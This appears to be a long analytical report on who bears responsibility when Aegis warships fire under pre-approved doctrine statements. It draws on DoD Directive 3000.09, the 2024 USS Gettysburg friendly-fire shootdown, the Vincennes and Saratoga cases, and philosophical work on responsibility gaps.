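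Nonjudicial punishment lies between a reprimand and a trial. A commander hears the case and can impose limited penalties, but the sailor does not get a criminal conviction. Most service members can refuse it and demand a court-martial, but those attached to a ship cannot.

Dereliction of duty is an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether willfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. A sailor who tried to sort out a crowded screen in 20 seconds and got it wrong might only have been inept, which is not dereliction. Article 92 also covers violations of general orders, such as the instruction's uppercase rules, and prosecutors do not have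 to prove that the accused knew of those orders.

The captain's choice of conditions would be hard to prosecute as dereliction. Because there is no official minimum speed to compare it with, prosecutors would have to show that no reasonably careful captain would have approved 450 knots given what was known at the time. It would be easier to prove that the captain had skipped a required step. This rewards a captain for following the procedure, even if the resulting statement is poor. An admiral deciding whether to remove the captain from command can consider the statement itself.

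### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, ranks above the Navy's own rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The current one took effect on January 25, 2023.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out the Defense Department's categories. Auto-Special fits the operator-supervised autonomous category, where Work also places Aegis. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Auto SM is probably semi-autonomous, because a person still decides whether to fire at each track.

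In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. It does not set out how much judgment a captain must use in a given situation, and "appropriate" has no official definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

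This flexibility makes sense for Aegis. A saturation attack may leave no time for human judgment beyond the approval given weeks earlier, whereas a single slow drone leaves minutes for a person to look at it. But the flexibility also makes the phrase a poor test of whether a captain did enough. After a mistaken shot, the captain could argue that the level of judgment was appropriate to the expected attack, and a critic could reply that it was inappropriate to the traffic that appeared.

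The directive also requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. On an Aegis ship, the captain authorizes by approving the statement, the tactical action officer directs its use, and sailors at the consoles operate the system. The directive does not assign these roles to particular ranks, but together they cover everyone in the example from the captain down. The captain and the tactical action officer must each take appropriate care, even if the other has done so.

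Designers must also make clear to trained operators which actions the system will perform and which ones people must perform. They must provide feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the system completes engagements within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and that otherwise it stops or prompts an operator for more input. Doctrine statements expose a weakness in this requirement. The friendly fighter meets every condition the captain entered, so the computer has no indication that the captain would want the jet spared and would not stop or prompt an operator.

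### The exception for crewed ships

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts some defensive systems from this review. To qualify, a system must have an operator supervising it and engage materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people. It must also be for local defense against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with people in them or on vehicles and vessels with people aboard. Auto-Special on a destroyer under missile attack fits this description closely. An aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with a pilot in it, though the exemption does not make this explicit.

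The exemption makes sense, given how little time a crew has to shoot down a sea-skimming missile. It covers only the senior review. The system still has to go through the ordinary acquisition process, and the requirements for testing, understandable controls and appropriate care still apply. The department should record why the system qualifies, once before development and again before fielding.

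A system qualifies for the exemption based on how the department intends crews to use it, so the exemption does not itself forbid a captain from leaving Auto-Special on throughout a quiet month. But a captain who did so would be using it outside the emergency that justifies the exemption, and would have trouble showing appropriate care if the system shot down a friendly jet.

The directive requires the military departments, including the Navy, to monitor whether changes to a weapon's design or operating environment call for more testing. This duty could take some of the burden off the captain. A software update that alters how the computer estimates speed is plainly such a change. A new doctrine statement typed in at sea is harder to classify, because it changes what the ship will fire at without changing the software.

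The Pentagon reviews the weapon and its intended use, but the captain has to decide which tracks meet the statement, who may activate it, what warning justifies activation, how long it stays on and who must watch while it is on. A captain who gets one of these wrong cannot defend that decision by citing the Pentagon's approval of the weapon.

### A revision that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by about September 3, and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

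The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also makes commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken engagements.

Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American forces (Gallego, 2026). His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For Aegis, that is a better question than the usual one of whether a human is in control, because the ship in the example fired on friendly forces even though one human had approved the rule, another had activated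 it and several others were watching.

Congress may go further than the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 and that still had to pass the full Senate and the House. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the present requirement to design weapons so that personnel can exercise that judgment. If a captain approved 30 doctrine statements in an hour without properly reading them, a well-designed console might satisfy the present wording but would not satisfy the draft's.

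The draft would also require ways to intervene and take manual control, which Aegis already has in its key and abort button. The draft's requirement to keep records of target selection data and logic might matter more. With such a record, an investigator could see which statement selected the jet and which of its conditions the jet met, instead of reconstructing this from the memories of a shaken watch team. The bill would make the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, responsible for ensuring that these systems work against realistic enemies. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

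### Deveraux's rules for using the weapon

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, an Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the attention to design has left commanders with little guidance on when, where and how to use an autonomous weapon, although Directive 3000.09 explains how to get one approved and tested. Deveraux thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on what an operator can do after activation. People also exercise control when they design the weapon, give it a mission and set its limits.

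The criticism of the directive is fair. The directive covers the employment of weapons, but the phrase "appropriate care" doesn't help a captain decide whether to activate a statement at 1:50 or wait until 2:00. Aegis captains are better placed than most commanders because the Navy has decades of practice with review boards, written delegations and tests on arrival. But a practice is weaker than a published requirement. If a captain skips the test, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a rule required it.

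Deveraux proposes guidance on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Certification would require training for anyone who plans for or uses autonomous weapons. One organization would be in charge of the training, and those who complete it would receive a formal qualification. The Navy already has a course for tactical action officers, but on an Aegis ship the proposal would also cover members of the review board, who plan for the weapon's use and might not be on watch when it fires.

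Deveraux argues that proper planning of a lawful engagement by a trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement for appropriate judgment. This argument fits a planned strike better than a doctrine statement. Staff who plan a strike can study a particular target at a particular time, but the review board approves conditions that may be in place for weeks before anything meets them, so it cannot exercise judgment about the particular aircraft that eventually does. Deveraux also warns against reserving the authority to fire for unnecessarily high levels of command, which agrees with Hawley's complaint about Patriot in 2003.

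Just Security raises a similar difficulty with drones sent against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may still hunt for them one by one, or how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if they did so unlawfully. The delay can be much longer for a captain, whose approval may be three weeks old.

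Deveraux's restrictions could reduce this problem. They might limit the types of target and the situations in which a unit may use the weapon, and a checklist would make the unit set further limits for each mission. An expiry time would be a useful limit for a doctrine statement, because the captain would then have to approve it again with current information about friendly flights. However, the approval might expire in the middle of an attack.

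Deveraux treats missile defense as a special case, an accepted necessity that involves teamwork between people and machines rather than the use of autonomous weapons. This distinction helps separate a ship's defenses from drones that hunt for targets. But the Pentagon's definition counts Auto-Special as autonomous, and the captain's responsibility under Navy Regulations is the same either way.

The proposals on accountability concern what happens after an unintended engagement. Deveraux wants fixed procedures for reporting and investigating, and a way to share the lessons with everyone who develops the weapon, trains its crews or uses it. This might include a database of mishaps like the one the military keeps for aviation. The Senate committee's draft has a similar repository, which would also record near misses. On an Aegis ship, a near miss could be a harmless aircraft that met a statement's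 criteria during a test with the key at red. The crew of the next ship in the region could then learn of it before writing their own statements.

Captains may hesitate to report near misses if doing so could get them relieved of command. Military aviation keeps safety investigations separate from those that can lead to punishment for this reason, and a database of doctrine statement errors would probably need the same separation.

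## What investigations have decided

A real incident resembles the invented example of the jet whose transponder reply was lost. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation, and the Navy released a heavily redacted version of his 152-page report in December 2025. The report is the best recent evidence of how the Navy judges a captain whose ship has fired on its own side.

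### What the watch believed

A few hours earlier the strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthis. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Air Force Times reported that the Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. By the end of the night his crew thought every friendly aircraft was back aboard the carrier.

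Several aircraft were still in the air. The cruiser's watch team labeled two of them "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the first was a tanker on its approach to the carrier. Its two aviators saw the cruiser's missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn toward them. It passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

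The ship had many possible ways to learn that these were friendly jets, and something went wrong with nearly all of them.

| Evidence that the jets were friendly | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF replies | The ship's displays showed old replies or left out current ones |
| Position reports over Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft | The link failed for about three hours that evening and had worked poorly for weeks |
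| The cruiser's own radar | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| The radar plane overhead | Its radar was faulty too |
| The plan for the night's flights | The cruiser took no part in planning the strike, and the air defense brief did not reach every unit |
| Radio calls to cease fire | The watch ignored them or did not hear them |

The IFF fault did the most harm because the people on duty did not know about it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and that the incoming team was unaware of the malfunction.

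A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a missile to a watchstander who knows the equipment is failing. Suppose that ten friendly jets and one missile approach a ship. If the equipment loses 1% of friendly replies, an object that shows no reply is the missile about ten times in eleven. If it loses half of them, the object is the missile only one time in six. The incoming team in effect acted as if the equipment were losing about 1% of replies, when the true share may have been closer to half.

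### A retired captain's account

Kevin Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers before he retired, published a more technical account in early 2025, months before the Navy released anything. It appears in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer does not name his sources, so his details deserve less weight than the investigators' findings, but several fit what the Navy later disclosed.

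He writes that the strike group was at "Air Warning Red", meaning it was under attack, and that in this state the defending ships had to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". As a safeguard, Aegis automatically queries the target's transponder before any missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid encrypted reply.

By his account, the safeguard failed because three kinds of message were getting stuck in the Command and Decision computer: the aircraft's reports of their own position, reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators, and encrypted IFF replies. The engineers who supplied the software knew it had faults and did not tell the ship's crew.

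Two sailors nevertheless identified the jet correctly. One received a valid reply from it, but the ship then cut back its radar to land the helicopter, and when the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. If Eyer is right, the other sailor recognized the jet from its radar signals, but the Gettysburg's captain never heard about it. The sailor seems to have reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report stayed in the computer. In Calfee's simulation, a friendly radar signal was the strongest single piece of evidence in an aircraft's favor.

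Eyer also faults the crew, saying they knew another system was out of action and had failed to report it. That system pools radar data among ships and, he says, would have shown the jet's identity.

### What the Navy had settled beforehand

No public account states which of the four Aegis engagement settings (Manual, Semi-Auto, Auto SM or Auto-Special) was active. The investigators write of the captain's "decision to engage", which suggests that he gave an order about these particular tracks and makes Auto-Special unlikely.

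Two earlier decisions still shaped the shot. The first was to put the rule for Air Warning Red in force. If Eyer describes it correctly, the rule is to treat an unidentified track as a target until somebody shows that it is a friend. The condition "no friendly IFF reply" in the invented doctrine statement had the same effect, but on the Gettysburg people applied the rule. The rule makes sense when missiles are arriving, but only if the IFF equipment works. Eyer does not say who had put it in force, and it is unclear from the published findings how much freedom the captain had to depart from it.

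The second was the engineers' decision to have a valid reply block the shot. This block is useful because a doctrine statement cannot forbid a shot. But the computer cannot distinguish a jet that sent no reply from one whose reply never got through, and it allows the shot in both cases.

With a well-chosen doctrine statement, a computer might have done better than the crew that night. Jets slow down to land, so a statement that required a speed of at least 450 knots would not have fired on the first one if it had already slowed below that. The published accounts do not include its speed. A statement that fired at any track labeled as a hostile missile would have fired on both jets, because the watch had labeled them that way.

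### The finding against the captain

News outlets disagree about one word of the main finding. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the investigators as calling the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Washington Times, Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* have the same wording. Only TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The investigators very probably wrote "reasonable", because four of the five outlets use it and military law measures neglect against what a reasonably prudent person would have done.

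The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, including information he had not taken in. He thought missiles were coming at the group, and he would have been right to fire if they had been, but the investigators did not judge him on that belief alone. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. They wrote that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team in the combat information center was unable to help him regain it.

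They also considered the ship's condition before that night. In the passage that TWZ quotes, they listed the faulty IFF and data links and the weak skills of the watch, and held that the captain had been able to understand and mitigate both. By that reasoning, he was partly at fault for the condition in which his ship entered the fight. An investigator could apply the same reasoning to a captain who left an Auto-Special doctrine statement active while the IFF equipment kept failing, because that captain would also have had the chance to notice the problem and deal with it.

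Eyer's account is hard to reconcile with this finding, because if the engineers never told the ship about the software faults, the captain could hardly have understood their cause. He could have known the symptoms, since watchstanders told investigators that the IFF equipment failed often, and he could have ordered the crew to stop treating a missing reply as grounds for suspicion. According to TWZ, nobody properly reported the failures up the chain of command, which would leave the captain responsible for a problem his crew had not fully described to him.

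He was also the strike group's air and missile defense commander. The ship deployed in that role, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), and the cruiser's captain normally fills it. Investigators found that the commander had not fully approved the air wing's defense brief for that night. It is unclear whether he withheld approval or nobody asked him in time.

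### Who else could have stopped it

The investigators concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot. They found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to speak up, as the Navy had trained them to, but did not. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the outlet that superiors must override an order that looks wrong or dangerous.

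This is command by negation one level higher than the tactical action officer's. Eyer writes that the admiral and the battle watch captain, who follows the fight for the admiral, could have stopped the engagement with a word.

Nearly five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, but for most of that time an order would have come too late to affect the two shots. The first report came at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, and the cruiser had fired its second missile by 11:26. An order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second launch, or a little later if the crew could still destroy the missile in flight. The rest of the delay left the third jet in danger, along with anyone else the crew might have mistaken for a missile. The strike group's lawyer was the first officer to notice on the group's displays that a supposed enemy missile was a friendly track.

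A minute is little time for officers on another ship to learn of a mistake, believe it and issue an order. Hawley criticized the Army's inquiry into the 2003 loss of an F-18 for expecting something similar of a Patriot crew. That criticism has less force here because the investigators also blamed the strike group for its conduct in the preceding hours, when people knew that jets were still returning and the cruiser's equipment was unreliable.

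Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame when he signed off on the investigation, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to ask more questions and better support the group's operations. His admission concerns the state of the ships' equipment and the group's lack of practice together. A captain cannot decide how long his ship trains with the carrier whose jets it will have to recognize. The Gettysburg had rejoined the group only three days before the shootdown. It had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had been apart from the carrier for nearly 60% of its time under way during the deployment.

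The admiral's statement did not soften the finding against the captain. In the investigators' view, the captain made a bad decision, and the fleet commander had made such a decision more likely by letting a poorly prepared group go into combat.

### What happened to them

The Navy has kept most of the consequences secret. A senior Navy official told reporters that there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved. According to the Washington Examiner, the official said these ranged from taking away a sailor's qualification to stand a particular watch until the sailor earned it back to administrative procedures under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The official declined to say who received what, and the released report omits names and punishments. Some of the aviators had posted their own accounts to squadron mates, and these later reached social media. Investigators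 found that the aircrew were upset at what they saw as a lack of accountability.

Hodges left the Gettysburg on January 30, 2025, at a change-of-command ceremony at sea. Air Force Times writes that he "was relieved from his post", which could wrongly suggest that he was fired. The Navy says an officer "relieves" a predecessor at any handover, and uses the word that way in its notice of this one. Hodges had commanded the ship since February 2023, about the usual two years. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Navy officials told Military.com he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. It adds that an at-sea ceremony is uncommon and that the investigations were still open.

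The Navy removed the Truman's captain in February 2025, after the carrier collided with a merchant ship, because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. Nothing public shows a similar decision about Hodges. Eyer thought Hodges's career was over anyway, and took the lack of a formal firing as a sign that responsibility for the shootdown extended well beyond the ship.

### Repairs and retraining

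A senior officer told TWZ and other reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the Aegis Weapon System. Another officer said that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that more than 30 surface ships had taken part in the sustained fighting at the time. The repair was still under way in December 2025.

On all of those ships, the fault made a doctrine statement with the condition "no friendly IFF reply" riskier than even a careful review board could have known, because the Navy had not yet traced the problem. A test with the key at red might have revealed the intermittent fault, provided that it appeared during the test and enough friendly jets flew past.

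The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its surface warfare development center, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of units. Breaking Defense reports that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for adding lessons from such mishaps to future training. The senior official who described these changes would not promise that they addressed everything that could go wrong. No published figures show whether crews now identify aircraft more accurately.

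The Navy's repairs make blame harder to assign. Investigators criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's equipment, and the Navy then paid to make that equipment more accurate. The criticism and the repairs can both be right. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that did not speak up, and poor cohesion across the group. It mentions neither the equipment nor the captain's decision.

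### The Vincennes and the rule that might have saved an airliner

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire during a fight with Iranian gunboats; the missiles were not fired by an automatic setting.

Before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, it sent repeated radio warnings, as the rules for the Gulf required. During the encounter, its captain, Will Rogers, also told the regional commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he let it come considerably closer before firing. A computer given the same rule would have fired at 20 miles. The extra time could have saved the airliner, but during it Rogers's crew wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending toward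 the ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his findings support much of Scharre's claim that well-written doctrine "should not have fired". The ship's recordings confirmed that the airliner was climbing along its airway and transmitting a civilian IFF code. Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if his only information had come from Command and Decision.

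The report of a military code came from an operator's misuse of his IFF equipment. He had queried the aircraft just after takeoff and left the equipment aimed at the airfield, where it apparently picked up a reply from another aircraft on the ground. He reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought that sailors under stress had then unconsciously distorted later information to fit the idea of an attack, a bias that a doctrine statement does not have.

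A statement written for sea-skimming missiles would not have covered the airliner, but the crew feared an F-14. A statement meant to stop an F-14 would have had to cover aircraft at the medium heights and moderate speeds at which airliners also fly, so it would have needed another condition to tell the two apart. The obvious one was to exempt any aircraft sending a civilian code, but military aircraft can send that kind of code too, so an attacking F-14 could easily have avoided automatic fire by sending one.

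Scharre is therefore right about the data the computer held, but it is less clear that he is right about how a worried captain in 1988 would have set it to respond. Fogarty was investigating what the crew had done, so he had no reason to test rules that nobody had used.

His inquiry reached a very different conclusion about responsibility from the Gettysburg's. He recommended no disciplinary action because he judged Rogers's decision by the reports Rogers received, which described an attacking fighter. The Gettysburg's investigators judged their captain by all the information available to the ship. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, since his own ship's displays showed the aircraft's correct altitude. The two inquiries were 36 years apart and dealt with different facts, so they are not good evidence of a settled change in policy, but they do show that the choice of standard can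 decide the outcome.

### Saratoga and Chancellorsville

The best-known firing of this kind closely matches the accidental "arm and tune" launch that the Naval Safety Center described. On the night of October 1, 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea, the carrier USS Saratoga fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, killing five of the destroyer's crew, including its captain.

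Officers on the Saratoga had decided to run a simulated attack without notice. They woke the missile team, and some of its members did not learn that it was a drill. The officers who gave permission did not realize that the sailors at the consoles took "arm and tune" to mean preparing to fire real missiles. The Saratoga did not carry Aegis, and no automatic setting fired the missiles.

The script covered the drill and a person launched the missiles, but it is hard to identify anyone who decided to attack a Turkish ship. The Navy disciplined the carrier's captain as well as people below him, so he answered for a launch he neither ordered nor wanted. That makes the case a useful precedent for doctrine, though an imperfect one, because he had not approved in advance any rule that called for firing at the Muavenet. The failure was more like a misunderstanding in which a review board and a captain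 use the same words for different things.

On November 16, 2013, a target drone hit the Aegis cruiser Chancellorsville while the ship was testing its combat system off southern California. Two sailors suffered minor burns. The exercise called for the crew to track the drone, and the Navy at first said publicly that the drone had malfunctioned.

The drone flew into the ship because of a malfunction. It is harder to judge whether the crew should have shot it down, because they had good reason to expect it to come toward them and then turn away. In such an exercise a captain would want every automatic setting off, or the key at red, so that the ship did not destroy a drone it was only supposed to follow. That precaution also leaves the ship only seconds to respond if the drone keeps coming. Whoever designs the exercise makes that trade-off in advance, and the watch has to work within it. A ship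 can be hit because its rules restrict when it may fire, though an accident with an unarmed drone is weak evidence of how a crew would treat a real missile.

### No public shot under Auto-Special

No public investigation appears to have examined a missile launch by a US warship under Auto-Special. The closest parallel is the 2003 shootdown of an F-18 by a Patriot battery whose crew was operating under rules it had not written.

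This does not prove that Auto-Special is safe, because captains seldom activate it. Suppose that crews had switched it on ten times with friendly aircraft nearby and had no accident. Even if the setting shot down a friendly aircraft in one activation out of four, there would be about a 6% chance of ten activations without an accident. After 1,000 activations without an accident, the risk per activation would very probably be below one in 300. The Navy has not published the number of activations or said whether it counts them.

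Public accounts are just as unclear about successful engagements. Some of the shots ships fired in the Red Sea may have been automatic, but the accounts do not include the setting used. The Navy is much more open about investigating its mistakes than about how it succeeds, but even the Gettysburg report was released without much of its most technical material.

Investigators have judged captains who ordered a shot, and one whose crew launched missiles during a drill because of a misunderstanding. They have not publicly judged a captain for a rule that the computer carried out while he or she was doing something else. The Gettysburg's investigators asked what information was available to the captain when he decided to fire. If the ship had fired under Auto-Special, they would first have had to settle whether he made that decision when he approved the statement, when someone activated it, or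 in the seconds when the watch could still have turned the key.

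## Dividing responsibility for a shot authorized in advance

Aegis officers trace an automatic shot back to a decision by the captain. Galluch told Scharre that the goal is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even under Auto-Special. Scharre calls doctrine the embodiment of the captain's intent. On this view, a shot at 2:00 in the morning carries out a decision the captain made three weeks earlier, much as a bank's monthly payment carries out an instruction the customer no longer thinks about.

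Work's 2021 principles support this view. He treats activation as the human decision, and he thinks people have exercised enough judgment as long as the engagement follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. People must also take responsibility for any uncertainty about how a step will turn out.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for the captain's responsibility has four premises:

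- Authorship: the captain chose the conditions under which the ship would fire.
- Knowledge: the captain knew, or could have found out, what sorts of track would meet those conditions.
- Control: the captain could have refused the statement, changed it or kept it switched off.
- Timing: nothing that happened between the approval and the shot turned it into somebody else's decision.

If all the premises hold, the captain decided to fire and is responsible for the result. The captain is accountable even if one of the premises fails, because accountability comes with command, but the premises matter for deciding whether the captain was at fault.

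The premise of authorship is the easiest to defend because an Aegis captain, unlike a Patriot crew, can read each condition and strike it out. It makes little difference that the review board drafted the statement and a petty officer typed it in, just as a person who signs a contract is bound by it even if a lawyer wrote it. The premise is weaker when the captain inherited the statement last week and has not yet had time to read it.

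*Meaningful human command* models its proposed directives for autonomous weapons on the documents in which patients choose in advance which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Such a document carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with doctors at length than if they talked only once, and misleading information can undermine it. Likewise, a commander who received only some of the facts because someone else had an agenda would not have decided freely enough to be morally responsible. A review board that hid a bad test result would therefore take on much of the captain's fault, but a captain who never asked for the test results could not use the same excuse.

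The captain has less control during a saturation attack, when the alternative to Auto-Special may be losing the ship. But the captain chose the conditions for automatic fire in the weeks before, when there was time to refuse or narrow them.

The premise about timing is the weakest. *Meaningful human command* acknowledges that advance care documents often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, and that a patient's condition can change quickly. A doctor can at least consider what the patient would want now, while the Aegis computer cannot depart from the doctrine statement.

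Work describes a similar worry about the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon abandoned it without fielding it because leaders thought it was too likely to attack the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or flew for longer.

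Time has the same effect on a doctrine statement. Suppose a friendly jet that meets a statement's conditions flies past once every 50 hours on average. If the statement is active for ten minutes, the chance of firing on such a jet is about 0.3%. Over ten hours, it is about 18%. The captain approved the same words in both cases, so most of the added risk comes from whoever left the statement active.

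The argument therefore works well for the conditions but less well for when the crew uses them. The officer who activates the statement also decides whether the captain's assumptions still hold, and so does each officer who takes over the watch while the statement is active.

### Whether the captain could have foreseen it

The captain might reply that nobody could have predicted this particular jet. Discussions of this objection usually start from two philosophical papers, but neither helps an Aegis captain much.

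Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. When a machine learns, people may not meet these conditions. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. He calls such cases a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed.

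Matthias does not extend this to every computer. If a system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, people can inspect the rules at any time and correct them. A doctrine statement is such a rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, makes the same distinction between Aegis and newer weapons that use machine learning. Engineers can work out afterward why Aegis produced a given result, but they often can't for a trained network.

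In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a choice they did not control, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He compares such robots to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible. Since he believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using these robots would be unethical.

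Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. An Aegis captain is in much the same position as an officer ordering artillery fire, who accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place and remains responsible if they do.

Philosophers call this kind of reply "tracing." A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we trace the fault back to the decision to drink before driving. The driver only had to foresee that driving drunk could kill someone, not which pedestrian would step into the road. Similarly, the captain is at fault even without having foreseen this jet, because friendly jets sometimes fly low and fast, transponders sometimes fail, and a careful captain would have considered that both could happen at once.

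Tracing works less well when doctrine statements interact, as in the earlier example of an airliner that detours around a storm. An investigator can read both statements after the accident, but even a careful board might have missed their combined effect beforehand.

Perhaps nobody was at fault in such a case. Matthias accepts that this happens. He thinks that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society should bear the cost. But Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The Navy's rule on command at least gives them a captain who must explain what happened. Sparrow would object to punishing that captain for something beyond his or her control, but requiring an explanation is not punishment.

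### When other people wrote the rule or the software

A captain may also point to the many people who contributed to the shot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people and technical components share the work and affect one another, so the more complex the system, the harder it is to say afterward who was responsible.

Matthias uses the example of a candle to divide responsibility between a machine's user and its maker. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. By this test, the captain is responsible when an Aegis computer fires at a track that meets all of the captain's conditions, and the manufacturer is responsible if the jet sent a valid reply and the computer lost it.

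Sparrow adds that a manufacturer can shift responsibility by making clear that its weapon may attack the wrong target, because those who send it into battle anyway accept that risk. A supplier that told the ship about lost IFF replies would have a much better defense than one that kept the fault on an internal list. The warning must also reach someone who can act on it. If it stops at a technical office ashore, that office, rather than the captain, may be at fault.

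In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose a similar division for military AI, in which designers build the basic logic, commanders set the mission and its ethical limits, and supervisors can override the system as it runs. They hold that each remains responsible for their own part.

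Examining each person's part is more useful than looking for one person to blame, because one person's fault does not reduce another's. A captain who skipped the test on arrival was careless, even if an engineer also concealed a defect.

The American Mind's opinion essay *Machines Under Command* discusses commanders who declare "weapons free", which lets units fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. It argues that the commander is just as responsible for the consequences when the system is autonomous as when people operate the interceptors. If anything, this understates the captain's responsibility. Operators under "weapons free" still look at each target and may hold fire or make their own mistakes, whereas under Auto-Special nobody else has to decide anything about the jet before the ship fires on it.

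### When the watch could have stopped it

Scharre describes the people supervising Aegis as a natural fail-safe, because they can step outside the system's rigid rules and use judgment. If the ship fired on friendly forces while they watched, investigators might be tempted to blame them for failing in that role.

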